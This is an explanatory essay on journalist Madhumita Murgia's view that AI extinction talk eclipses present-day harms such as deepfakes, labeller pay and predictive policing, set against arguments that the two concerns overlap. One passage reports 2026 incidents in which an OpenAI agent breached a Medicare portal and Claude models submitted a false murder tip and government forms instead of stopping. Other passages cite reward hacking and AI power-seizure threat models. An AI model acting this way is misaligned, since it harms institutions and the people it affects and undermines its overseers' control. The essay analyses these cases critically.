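# Madhumita Murgia on existential risk and the present-day harms of AI

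## Murgia's book and the harms it documents

Madhumita Murgia is an Indian-British journalist who has written about artificial intelligence for more than a decade. Her book *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* (Picador, 2024) follows people whose lives AI systems have changed, often for the worse. She trained as an immunologist, worked at Wired UK and the Telegraph, and joined the Financial Times in 2016. The FT made her its first artificial intelligence editor in February 2023, according to Tobitt's *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech* (2023) in Press Gazette. In November 2026 the newspaper promoted her to tech and AI news editor, in charge of global coverage of both, as Roush reported in *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor* (2026).

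Murgia holds that people find it easier to discuss whether AI might one day wipe out humanity than to ask whom it already harms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present-day harms are those that AI systems already cause or worsen, such as sexual deepfakes, wrongful profiling and opaque control of pay. AI safety is the research and policy meant to keep AI systems, especially the most capable ones, from causing serious harm or escaping human control.

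The risk of human extinction from AI reached the public agenda in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world were already experiencing.

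Five months later the British prime minister, Sunak (2023), quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He called loss of control the most unlikely and extreme of the dangers and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He nonetheless announced an AI Safety Institute to cover risks from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The following week he hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not use the word "extinction". They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the matters needing attention.

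*Code Dependent* came out a few months after the summit and made the shortlist for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction. In Intelligence Squared's podcast interview *The Long Shadow of AI, with Madhumita Murgia* (2024), Murgia said that writing about AI, including her own, had focused on the magic of the technology, whose "sci-fi aura" hid its effects on everyday life. So she went to find ordinary people instead of entrepreneurs. In the Women's Prize's *In conversation with Madhumita Murgia*, she said she had looked in eight countries.

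### Data labellers and app workers

Data labellers tag images, text or video so that AI systems can learn from them. Murgia prefers the term "data labourer". The labellers she met in Nairobi mostly came from Kibera, a very large slum. They had previously sold chicken patties on the street, cleaned houses or worked on building sites. In Sofia the workers were refugees, mostly women from the Middle East, who labelled from home as freelancers. She visited a third group in Buenos Aires.

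Her pay figures vary between interviews, probably because she sometimes gives a single figure for the whole trade. She told Helena Vieira of the *LSE Business Review* that the Nairobi workers earned about $3 an hour and the Sofia workers $4. In *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour In Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an interview with Kavitha Iyer, she gives only the $4 figure, for the trade as a whole. Both interviews date from 2024 and the reporting is older, so neither figure shows what labellers earn now.

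Murgia reports benefits from these jobs as well as harms. Workers told her that the money put their children through school, paid their parents' medical bills or got the family a better home, even if it was still in Kibera. One labelling company, with operations in Kenya, Uganda and India, claimed in 2022 to have lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty, a total that includes workers' dependants. Her complaint is about how much of the money workers get and how much say they have. The Nairobi labellers worked to hourly targets with limited breaks, often did not know who the client was, and could not raise issues. Employers told her that higher wages would distort the local labour market, which she doubted, though she offered no evidence either way.

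Whether the Nairobi job counts as a harm depends on what it is compared with. It is a gain over construction work or unemployment, as Murgia says, but it looks like a bad deal that the worker has no way to improve when compared with the value of the product or with what a labeller in New Orleans would expect for the same task. The treatment of Heba, an Iraqi mother of three in Sofia, was a harm by any comparison. When the platform introduced shifts that stopped her working in the evenings, she complained directly to the client, and the platform suspended her for a month for doing so.

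Couriers and drivers for delivery and ride-hailing apps face a similar imbalance, with software managing them. The app's algorithm decides who gets each job and sets the pay, which varies with demand. Workers cannot see which variables it uses. A driver named Sami discovered by accident that he was being underpaid, then built a tool so that other drivers could check their own earnings. Nobody established whether the shortfall was an error or a policy. That uncertainty is a large part of the harm, because workers cannot dispute a wage if they cannot see how it was calculated. Murgia again reports benefits as well. The drivers and couriers valued choosing their own hours, and many of them were migrants with few other ways into work. The UK Supreme Court has also ruled that Uber drivers are workers, which entitles them to holiday and sick pay.

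### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to appear to show a real person. Murgia tells the stories of two women in particular, a mother in Sheffield who wrote poetry about mountaineering and an immigrant in Australia who was studying law. Fabricated images of both in violent pornography appeared online. The women she interviewed dreamt about the pictures. They took medication for anxiety, left social media and changed their hair for fear that someone would recognise them. Some got tattoos so that their bodies would be unfamiliar to people looking at the images.

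Murgia cites two percentages to show that such cases are not isolated. She correctly told Vieira that about 98% of deepfakes online are pornographic and that 99% of those depict women, but she gave Iyer the two figures the wrong way round. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI*, which checked the same figures after Northern Irish politicians used them, traces them to a 2023 report by the cybersecurity firm Security Hero, whose analysts examined 95,820 videos.

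The swap is a minor problem compared with how the firm found its videos. Its analysts went through the ten leading deepfake pornography sites and 85 YouTube channels, according to The Korea Times' *South Korea most targeted by deepfake crimes worldwide* (2024), and anyone who starts from pornography sites will find mostly pornography. *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023) used a different collection of clips and counted 1,528 male targets and 445 female ones. The 98% is therefore a weak estimate for deepfakes in general.

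The second percentage is much better supported, because studies of other sites found similar figures. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examined the largest open site of its kind, which hosted about 43,000 videos in November 2023, and identified the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% of whom were women. On Civitai, a site where users post paid requests for AI-generated material, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men, although only 24 of the 320 were openly sexual.

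These studies do not support Murgia's further claim, made to Vieira, that most victims are ordinary women outside the public eye and that the man responsible is often an acquaintance or a colleague. The ten most depicted people in the Security Hero data were all singers or actresses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which 99% of the abuse on deepfake pornography sites targeted female entertainers. On MrDeepFakes, 14% of the people examined fell far below the site's own threshold for celebrity, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. The site therefore depicted hundreds of private individuals despite claiming to exclude them, but they were not a majority.

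She may still be right that most victims are ordinary women. All these counts cover public websites, most of which cater to an interest in famous people. A man who uses a bot to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image may never post it where a researcher could find it. Nobody in this literature has measured that private use, so her claim remains an informed guess.

The law has changed since the book appeared. Murgia said in 2024 that making such images was still legal in most of the world, and that British police had been unable to act before the Online Safety Act took effect because the pictures were not real. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act now requires covered platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, according to Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Because this duty applies to copies that someone has reported, it does less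 about the problem Murgia likened to whack-a-mole, in which people download an image and later repost it.

### Predictions about children

Two of the book's cases concern officials who meant to help. In Amsterdam, the mayor's office worked with behavioural psychologists on a tool to predict which young people would commit serious crimes. It produced two lists, the first of young people who already had a criminal record, though not necessarily for a serious crime. The second consisted largely of their siblings, some of whom had never committed an offence. Murgia told Publishers Weekly that the records covered hundreds of children, mostly boys. Many had single mothers, and the majority came from Moroccan immigrant families.

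Teachers and social workers were supposed to step in early. In practice, families got a letter, often without an explanation, and police took an active part. Officers recognised boys in the street and called out their names. Some boys decided they might as well do what everyone expected of them. Drug gangs pressured others because the gangs knew police were already watching these boys. Diana, the mother of two boys on the list, felt that officials were blaming her and shutting her out. She wrote to the mayor, got a counsellor who worked with her, and came to think the scheme was "not all bad".

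Murgia calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. The mechanism is plausible and the testimony supports it, but interviews cannot establish whether being on the list led boys to offend. Many of them were listed because they had already been in some trouble, so some would probably have offended again without it. Measuring the list's effect would require comparing them with similar boys whom the city left off it. The interviews do show that families felt threatened by a programme meant to support them, which is a narrower finding but still a serious one.

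In Salta, in northern Argentina, a government official named Pablo worked with Microsoft on an algorithm to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. It was aimed at girls in poor, largely indigenous neighbourhoods in a Catholic region, at a time when abortion was illegal in Argentina. Murgia travelled there half expecting to find officials knocking on doors with predictions, but the project had stopped when Pablo left government. Nobody had used the data, and the girls' lives were no better. Pablo later founded a company that sells the idea to other governments in Latin America and Africa. An older resident walked Murgia round the neighbourhood and pointed out what it needed, including road repairs before the rains came and somewhere for young people to meet.

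Salta is the oddest of the cases because the injury is hard to identify. The state profiled girls for a benefit that never arrived, and it gave software the attention it might have given to drains and social workers. This is waste and intrusion more than damage, and Murgia presents it that way.

### Surveillance and medicine

The book also covers harm that a state intended its system to cause. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch found the app that police used in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have held many Uyghur Muslims in camps, and worked out which details of family life it tracked. Talking to relatives abroad could be enough to draw attention. Murgia also describes a smaller case in Hyderabad, where police gave no reason for photographing a Muslim activist who was out on his motorbike during the pandemic lockdown.

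Murgia's most hopeful chapter is about medicine. Ashita Singh, a doctor on the border of Maharashtra and Gujarat who mostly treats Bhil tribal communities, is helping to train and test a system that screens people for tuberculosis. The disease is curable, but people there die of it because nobody diagnoses them. Murgia imagines vans carrying the system to villages that have no doctor, and she thinks the downside is small: a false alarm at least gets someone examined, and a patient whom the system misses would probably have gone undiagnosed anyway. This understates the harm of a missed case, since a patient with a false all-clear may stop looking for help and go on infecting others. Murgia also warns that if patients have to pay, the tool will not reach the people who already go without doctors. When she gave these interviews, the system's benefit was still unproven.

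### How far the cases reach

Marie Oldfield gave the book its harshest review, in the *LSE Review of Books*. She finds the case studies compelling but nearly everything else weak. Murgia gives no method and no reason for choosing these subjects over others, Oldfield writes, and supports strong views with "cherry-picked research". The book, she says, never defines "algorithm", describes machine learning models incorrectly, and treats poor data as the driver of algorithmic bias when it need not be. It accepts the use of patients' X-rays without discussing consent, yet treats facial recognition as an invasion of privacy. She also argues that much of the book is about workers' rights, refugees and the global economy rather than AI, despite its title.

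Technical mistakes weaken Murgia's explanation of why a system went wrong, but not Diana's account of the letter or the month that Heba lost. The charge of imbalance fits poorly with the better incomes and medical promise Murgia reports, and with her description of her findings on labellers as "mixed and unexpected". She said her aim was to ask people how AI had changed their lives, and long interviews are a reasonable way to do that.

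Oldfield's complaint about selection is harder to answer. Murgia concludes that AI bears most heavily on migrants, precarious workers, minorities and women, and told Iyer that she had not planned to show this. But she had set out to look beyond Silicon Valley, at ordinary people in places where readers would not expect to find AI, and a reporter who does that will meet many people with little power. Chosen cases can prove that a harm occurs and show how it happens and what it does to a person, but not how common it is. Readers cannot learn from the book how many cities have run lists like Amsterdam's, or what share of couriers an app has underpaid. The deepfake chapter avoids this limit only because other people have collected figures on deepfakes.

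Murgia partly agrees with the complaint that the book is not really about AI. She told Vieira that the things to fix are human error, regulatory failure and institutional bias, all of which people understand better than the technology.

The cases also don't show why these harms get less attention than they deserve, if they do. No official in Amsterdam or Salta neglected a family because he was worried about extinction. Murgia does describe one harm that another topic crowds out. She says public discussion of deepfakes is about elections and democracy, and "women's issues are dampened". But the other topic in that case is political disinformation, which is also a present-day harm.

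## What Murgia says about existential risk and AI safety

Murgia's cases do not explain why people would neglect such harms, but she offered an explanation in *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2024) for the non-profit site Tech Policy Press. That explanation is her clearest statement on extinction, and it takes up only part of one answer.

### One answer in June 2024

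Hendrix had asked Murgia what she now made of techno-optimism and Silicon Valley's version of the future, not about extinction. She replied that she had started out believing technology could solve problems, partly because she had trained as a scientist and partly because that was the outlook at Wired, but had since become a realist. She said the people who build AI are optimistic and often do not see the harm it already causes.

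Murgia said the conversation was about "a far future where AI might wipe out humanity". People seemed "much more comfortable" discussing existential risk and long-term safety than asking how AI is failing today, whom it is harming and how to fix basic problems of accountability. "We're avoiding that conversation," she said. She put this down largely to a tendency among the makers of technology to look past messy human problems. She proposed bringing in sociologists and philosophers, as well as teachers, doctors and others whose work AI will change.

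Murgia bases her claim that AI already fails people on an explanation she gave earlier in the interview. Predictive systems are statistical, so they will make mistakes. People trust computers too much, so nobody catches the mistakes, and an error in software spreads much further than one official's error would. The cases in her book support this part of her argument well, at least as an account of how harm happens.

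The rest of her claim has less support. She gave no evidence of what people discuss or avoid, and it is unclear whom she meant by "we". The word seems to include the public, but she mainly blamed the makers of AI. It is easier to believe that AI executives avoid the subject of present-day harms than that governments and newspapers do. "Far future" is also open to dispute. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the year before to warn that AI could "soon" surpass humans in intelligence, according to Fast Company. If he is right about the timing, people who discuss extinction are not looking so far ahead.

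Her answer also falls short of the distraction claim, which is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present-day harms. She did not use the word "distraction", though her "instead" and "avoiding" do suggest that one conversation has replaced the other. But she attributes the problem to the makers' habit of mind. If she is right, that habit causes both the talk of extinction and the neglect of present harms, and ending the talk would not make anyone look at Amsterdam's list. A reader could therefore accept her whole diagnosis and still reject the distraction claim.

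Murgia has said little explicitly about existential risk. It does not come up in her 2024 interviews with the LSE Business Review, Publishers Weekly, Kavitha Iyer or Intelligence Squared. It is also absent from Esquire Singapore's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024) and from Patel and Murgia's *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*, a podcast interview for the consultancy Oliver Wyman. A month after the Hendrix interview came out, Hiten Patel asked her what the mainstream account of AI was missing. She talked about information overload and advised people to try a chatbot, perhaps to design a child's birthday invitation. She did not take the chance to say that talk of extinction was crowding out everything else. Her remark to Hendrix looks like something she believes but does not campaign on.

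Murgia's impression also describes a particular moment. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people had "stopped talking about the end of the world" and begun using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This is also an impression rather than a count, but it is nearly the opposite of Murgia's.

### The podcast series on superintelligence

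Seven months before she spoke to Hendrix, Murgia began a five-part series on the risk from advanced AI with John Thornhill, the FT's innovation editor. In *Superintelligent AI*, a season of the FT podcast Tech Tonic, Murgia and Thornhill (2023) asked how close companies were to building human-level AI and whether a "superintelligent" system, one far more capable than people, would threaten humanity's existence. The first episode came out on 14 November 2023, less than two weeks after the Bletchley summit.

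The guests included some of the best-known people on each side. In the first episode, Murgia and Thornhill spoke to Yoshua Bengio, who was concerned, and Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, who was not. They also interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been warning about AI for more than two decades. In the second episode, they asked why AI companies build these machines if even the companies fear them. They spoke to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement. They also spoke to LeCun again and to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

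After an episode on whether chatbots can think, Murgia and Thornhill turned to the ideas behind the pursuit of human-level AI, particularly those of the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford, set out some of the group's ideas. An unusual pair of critics then explained why its continuing influence worried them. Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, is among those who fear extinction, while Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, is known for her work on AI's harms to marginalised people. The final episode was about conscious machines.

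Murgia's own opinion is hard to infer from this. In the opening of the fourth episode, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, she explains that people like Sandberg see powerful AI as "the key to the evolution of the human species", but she doesn't judge that view. Her choice of guests is only weak evidence of what she thinks, since journalists often interview people they disagree with. Still, she clearly thought the subject worth five episodes, and her later complaint about what "we" discuss must also apply to her own work.

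Murgia had done most of the reporting for her book before extinction became front-page news, so she did not gather her cases as a reply to it. She told Esquire Singapore that she submitted the manuscript two months after ChatGPT came out, so in early 2023, some months before the extinction statement. She must have revised it later, because the closing pages mention the Bletchley Declaration.

### Auditing, racing and concentrated power

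Murgia wants much the same things as safety researchers on several practical matters. She told Hendrix that nobody yet knows how to audit what AI systems do, and she called for much more investment in the science of auditing, including how to evaluate a system, tell when it is going wrong and reduce its errors. She thought regulators in the United States and Britain had made a start. She named no organisation, but in Britain she may well have been thinking of Sunak's AI Safety Institute.

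Murgia says AI is difficult to audit because deep learning finds patterns that people cannot, so nobody can write down how a system got from its data to its answer. Until the science improves, she accepts using AI where a mistake would do little harm, such as in brainstorming or summarising a meeting. She thinks it should not be used for decisions that could change someone's health or job until the people using it know "for sure" how to audit it.

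This puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the system, and many safety researchers want the same burden for the most capable models. But for Murgia the burden depends on how the system is used, so an office tool for summarising meetings passes her test however powerful the underlying model is. A researcher who worries about a model escaping human control would want to test the model before anyone used it for anything.

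"For sure" is too strict a standard even for Murgia's own purposes. She told Patel that AI systems are "bound to go wrong", and even the tuberculosis tool she admires would not have met that standard. A workable rule would compare the system with whatever people have now, as she does when she discusses tuberculosis.

Hendrix also suggested to her that responsible companies face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each releases its product for fear that someone less careful will do so first. He thought this a false choice. Murgia agreed that there was a race and traced it to ChatGPT. She said the technology already existed, but not in a form made for consumers, and even its developers could not predict how popular it would become. Rivals that had worked on similar systems for years then decided that the public was ready. The race later grew to include competition between the United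 States and China, and so much money was at stake that going slowly was very difficult.

Safety researchers often describe the race as Murgia does, but some ask for much more. Haggstrom (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, wants AI development curbed as soon as possible. Murgia told Hendrix that "the genie's out of the bottle" on adoption. She wanted a better-educated society, including the chief executives and boards who buy these tools.

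Murgia discusses concentrated power more often than any risk from the technology itself. The notes to Suri and Murgia (2024), *Madhumita Murgia on Addressing Unintended Harms of AI*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, list as a key concern that a few companies control the data, capital and infrastructure. In the Esquire Singapore interview, she described governments that run on the services of four or five cloud providers, and said she could not see how a newcomer would compete with GPT-4 or Gemini without the same resources. She repeated the lawyer Cori Crider's comparison of these companies to the East India Company, which came to act like a state while the state came to rely on it.

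Murgia argues for legislation because, she said, companies had produced dozens of codes of conduct, but a corporation driven by profit cannot define what is ethical. Some researchers who study catastrophic risk also worry about extreme concentrations of power. They fear that a small group could permanently take away everyone else's say, whereas Murgia is mostly thinking about government contracts, competition and wages.

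### The ten questions

*Code Dependent* ends with ten questions for people to ask about AI. Murgia modelled them on the DiVincenzo criteria, a short list of conditions that a working quantum computer must meet. Her husband, who trained as a quantum physicist, used to talk about the criteria. She told Hendrix that her questions sit above regulation and policy but should help inform both.

Several of the questions she described to him are about money and accountability. What is a fair global wage for data labelling? How should companies compensate the writers, actors and musicians whose work trains their models? Who oversees a system that helps decide on public benefits, hospital care or bail, and can the person affected appeal to a human? Another question is whether the people deploying a system can be sure it breaks no rule they would apply to any other device.

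Murgia complains about attention to the far future, which makes the DiVincenzo criteria an odd model for her to use. As she pointed out, they were written decades ago, well before a practical quantum computer was in prospect, and physicists still use them. Safety researchers defend their work on future AI in much the same way, arguing that it is better to settle the conditions before the machine exists. Murgia's questions mostly concern systems already in use. But when she asks "who holds the pen at the end of the day", she is also asking about human control, though over a bail decision rather than the future of the species.

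### Stronger claims by other critics

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, goes further than Murgia. Google pushed her out in 2019, in part for organising employees against a Pentagon contract. According to Fast Company's summary, she sees Hinton's warnings as "a distraction from more pressing threats". In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw quotes her moral argument at length from a Slate interview. Whittaker says that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people are already at risk from AI systems. She argues that waiting for a threat that would also reach "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the harm to everyone else does not yet matter.

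The argument works well against anyone who ranks the two concerns in that way. Hinton came close to this on CNN when he said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. The argument works less well against the fear of extinction. A person can fear extinction without thinking that other harms should wait, and extinction would kill the poor along with the privileged. Murgia shares Whittaker's view of who suffers most, but she does not accuse people who worry about extinction of discounting anyone's suffering.

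Their remedies differ as well. Whittaker told Context that privacy laws and labour organising offer the best chance of curbing the technology companies, and that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk "building power and making demands". Murgia also takes hope from gig workers' unions, but in the Hendrix interview she asked for teachers and doctors to have a voice. That is a milder demand, because companies can listen to them without changing anything.

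Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, make the boldest version of the distraction claim. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, appeared in print in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They call the danger of extinction imaginary and argue that language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. They say that company laboratories claim otherwise in reports that outsiders cannot reproduce, that "AI doomers" cite these reports, and that regulators end up focusing on fantasies instead of wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination.

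Hanna and Bender were right to complain about secrecy. OpenAI would not describe the data behind GPT-4, so outsiders could not check whether the model had already seen the problems it was solving. But they also argued that extinction is a fantasy because machines cannot reason, and that argument has failed, because the leading models of 2026 solve difficult problems that nobody had solved before. This does not make extinction likely, nor does it weaken their list of present-day harms, since a wrongful arrest is just as wrongful whether or not the software can reason.

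Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes a position between theirs and Hinton's. In a tweet about an open letter on the dangers of AI, quoted by Techdirt, he called the long-term concerns "valid" but said that they had been "strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". Murgia is closer to him than to Hanna and Bender, although she does not claim that the diversion is strategic. She told Hendrix that nobody at the companies is evil, and she criticizes them for overlooking things. In these interviews she does not say that extinction is impossible, that safety research should stop, or that companies talk about extinction to escape regulation. She did tell Patel that she was "not at all pessimistic" about the outcomes of AI, but they were discussing how Silicon Valley might receive her book, so the remark is weak evidence of how she estimates the risk.

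## The case that the two concerns support each other

Murgia complains that one conversation has replaced another. Some researchers hold a complementary view, that present-day harms and existential risk share causes or remedies and that work on them need not compete. This view predates ChatGPT. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the split between the two camps a mistake. They told people who worry about the distant future to pay attention to the present, because policies and collaborations that researchers develop now could affect what happens later. They added that people who work on privacy and bias could learn from the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

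Defenders of this view are responding to the general claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, not to Murgia herself. They make three independent arguments: that both kinds of harm have the same causes, that present harms could add up to a catastrophe, and that the same laws would help with both.

### Shared causes

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might cause human extinction. First, people might misuse a system that works as intended. Researchers have already shown, for instance, that a program for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Second, a very capable system might pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly, and resist their attempts to correct it.

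Murgia's book contains small-scale examples of both misuse and badly specified goals. A man who makes a sexual deepfake is misusing a tool that works. Amsterdam's list, which included blameless siblings, is an example of a badly specified goal in city government. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a clearer example of a badly specified goal, from a computer racing game. Developers rewarded an AI player for points, expecting it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points.

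Opacity makes such mistakes harder to catch. If nobody can tell which facts a crime-prediction program relies on, nobody can check whether they are the wrong ones. The same ignorance would be far more dangerous in a system that could act against its makers. Kasirzadeh points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that work on interpretable models began with social risks and led to methods now aimed at existential ones.

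Even critics of extinction talk recognise concentrated power as a problem. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, complain that talk of annihilation makes privacy and bias seem trivial, and they would begin an ethical critique of AI with the power of the technology giants. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from the fear of catastrophe and reaches nearly the same conclusion, recommending that people who want to prevent one put particular effort into limiting concentrations of power.

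The argument doesn't cover every harm in Murgia's book. A transparent and carefully tested system could still depend on labellers earning $3 an hour. In Xinjiang, the police app seems to have done what the authorities wanted, so neither haste nor a badly specified goal explains the harm. Even if safety researchers learned to make an AI system do exactly what its owner intends, that wouldn't help the people its owner intends to watch or underpay.

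### Two agent incidents in 2026

Haste and poor control both played a part in two incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by browsing websites and filling in forms. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

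On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. On one of these, a page of the Philadelphia police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) also describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

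The direct damage seems to have been slight. The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, although the police pointed out that such cases involve grieving families. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident unacceptable, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

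Both were failures of control that affected real institutions, and both should concern either camp. A safety researcher will see AI systems going beyond what their makers intended, while a reader of *Code Dependent* will see companies experimenting on public services that had not agreed to take part. Either way, the remedy is to keep agents away from live systems until someone has good reason to expect that they will work as intended.

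Neither incident is much evidence that AI will cause extinction. Anthropic had asked the Claude model to perform tasks on random live pages, so the test's design was at least as much at fault as the model, which was not resisting anybody. Unlike most of the people in Murgia's cases, the prime minister and the big-city police force had no trouble getting attention once they knew what had happened. Diana, for example, had to write to the mayor before anyone helped her.

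### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, where emissions that matter little individually add up.

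Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are full of security holes, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Weakened markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer believe anything they are told. Governments busy with their own emergencies cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have coped with any one of these troubles in calmer times.

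Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19, which quickly turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. Covid shows that a shock can spread everywhere, but the world recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a shock from which the world could not recover. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment with invented figures, and she says the hypothesis needs computer simulations and better ways of measuring how risks combine.

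Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, explains more precisely how one harm could worsen another. His term "polycrisis" means a set of crises whose combined damage is greater than the sum of the damage each would do alone. He argues that this could happen because some harms reduce society's ability to deal with the rest:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals.
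- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.
- Rich people can buy their way out of many harms, so those with the most power to act have the least reason to.

The last of these is close to Murgia's own diagnosis of the people who build AI.

From there, Bales sees three routes to existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. Institutions could hand so many decisions to AI that humans no longer steer society, with systems pursuing easily measured goals, such as economic output, at the expense of what people care about. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society already in disarray. Only the third route requires AI that seeks power for itself, so someone who shares Hanna and Bender's scorn for superintelligence could still take the other two seriously.

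Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately leaves out ways AI might strengthen society, and he admits that harms can also offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents worse harm. Nobody has estimated which effect would be larger. Even so, some critics of extinction talk accept a version of the argument. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave society unable to cooperate against existential threats. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, and object that people who worry about the far future give it much less attention.

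The accumulation argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about some present-day harms, but not all of them. Surveillance, disinformation and mass unemployment could plausibly weaken a whole society. It is hard to see how the harm to a poet in Sheffield or an underpaid courier would do so, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. The argument also gives the wrong reason to care about many of Murgia's subjects. A woman whose face appears in violent pornography has a complaint whether or not her case contributes to the fall of civilisation. If her claim to attention depended on that contribution, she would have to wait until the harm threatened everyone, which is what Whittaker objects to.

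### Audits, incident reports and liability

Shared remedies are a more practical basis for cooperation, because people can support the same law for different reasons. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas make this case in *Bridging the gap* (2021), borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". Someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks the risk is a fantasy could both vote for compulsory audits without first agreeing about the risk.

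In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) propose that both camps manage risk the way companies do. They chart each danger by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They rate runaway AI as unlikely but enormously harmful, and biased decisions as almost certain but less damaging overall. Effort should then be proportionate to the size of each risk. Their example is a chemical company, where competent managers would treat both this year's spills and the eventual unsustainability of the whole business as real problems, preventing the first while preparing for the second.

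Sætra and Danaher admit that the method will not satisfy everybody. Putting discrimination and extinction on one chart is a political choice, and Emily Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher think there is still a chance, perhaps a slim one, that the two sides will agree on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military AI.

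The case for incident reporting got stronger in 2026. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the July tip on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach, and Albanese objected to the delay, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). A legal deadline would have helped, but someone also has to act on the report, and emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too.

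A reporting law written with such incidents in mind might require reports only from AI companies. That would not have helped Sami, the driver who had to discover his underpayment himself. To serve both concerns, the system would also have to accept reports from people affected by AI.

Liability suits present-day harms better than existential risk. It compensates people who have been harmed and gives companies a reason to be careful, so it works well for wrongful profiling and underpayment. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or be compensated, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies little reason to avoid that risk. Liability can reduce existential risk only indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller failures that have the same causes.

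### A compute threshold and an audit

Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. Lawmakers who worry about the most capable systems like to use it as a threshold for rules because it is fairly easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's abilities. The threshold also spares small firms from rules meant for large ones.

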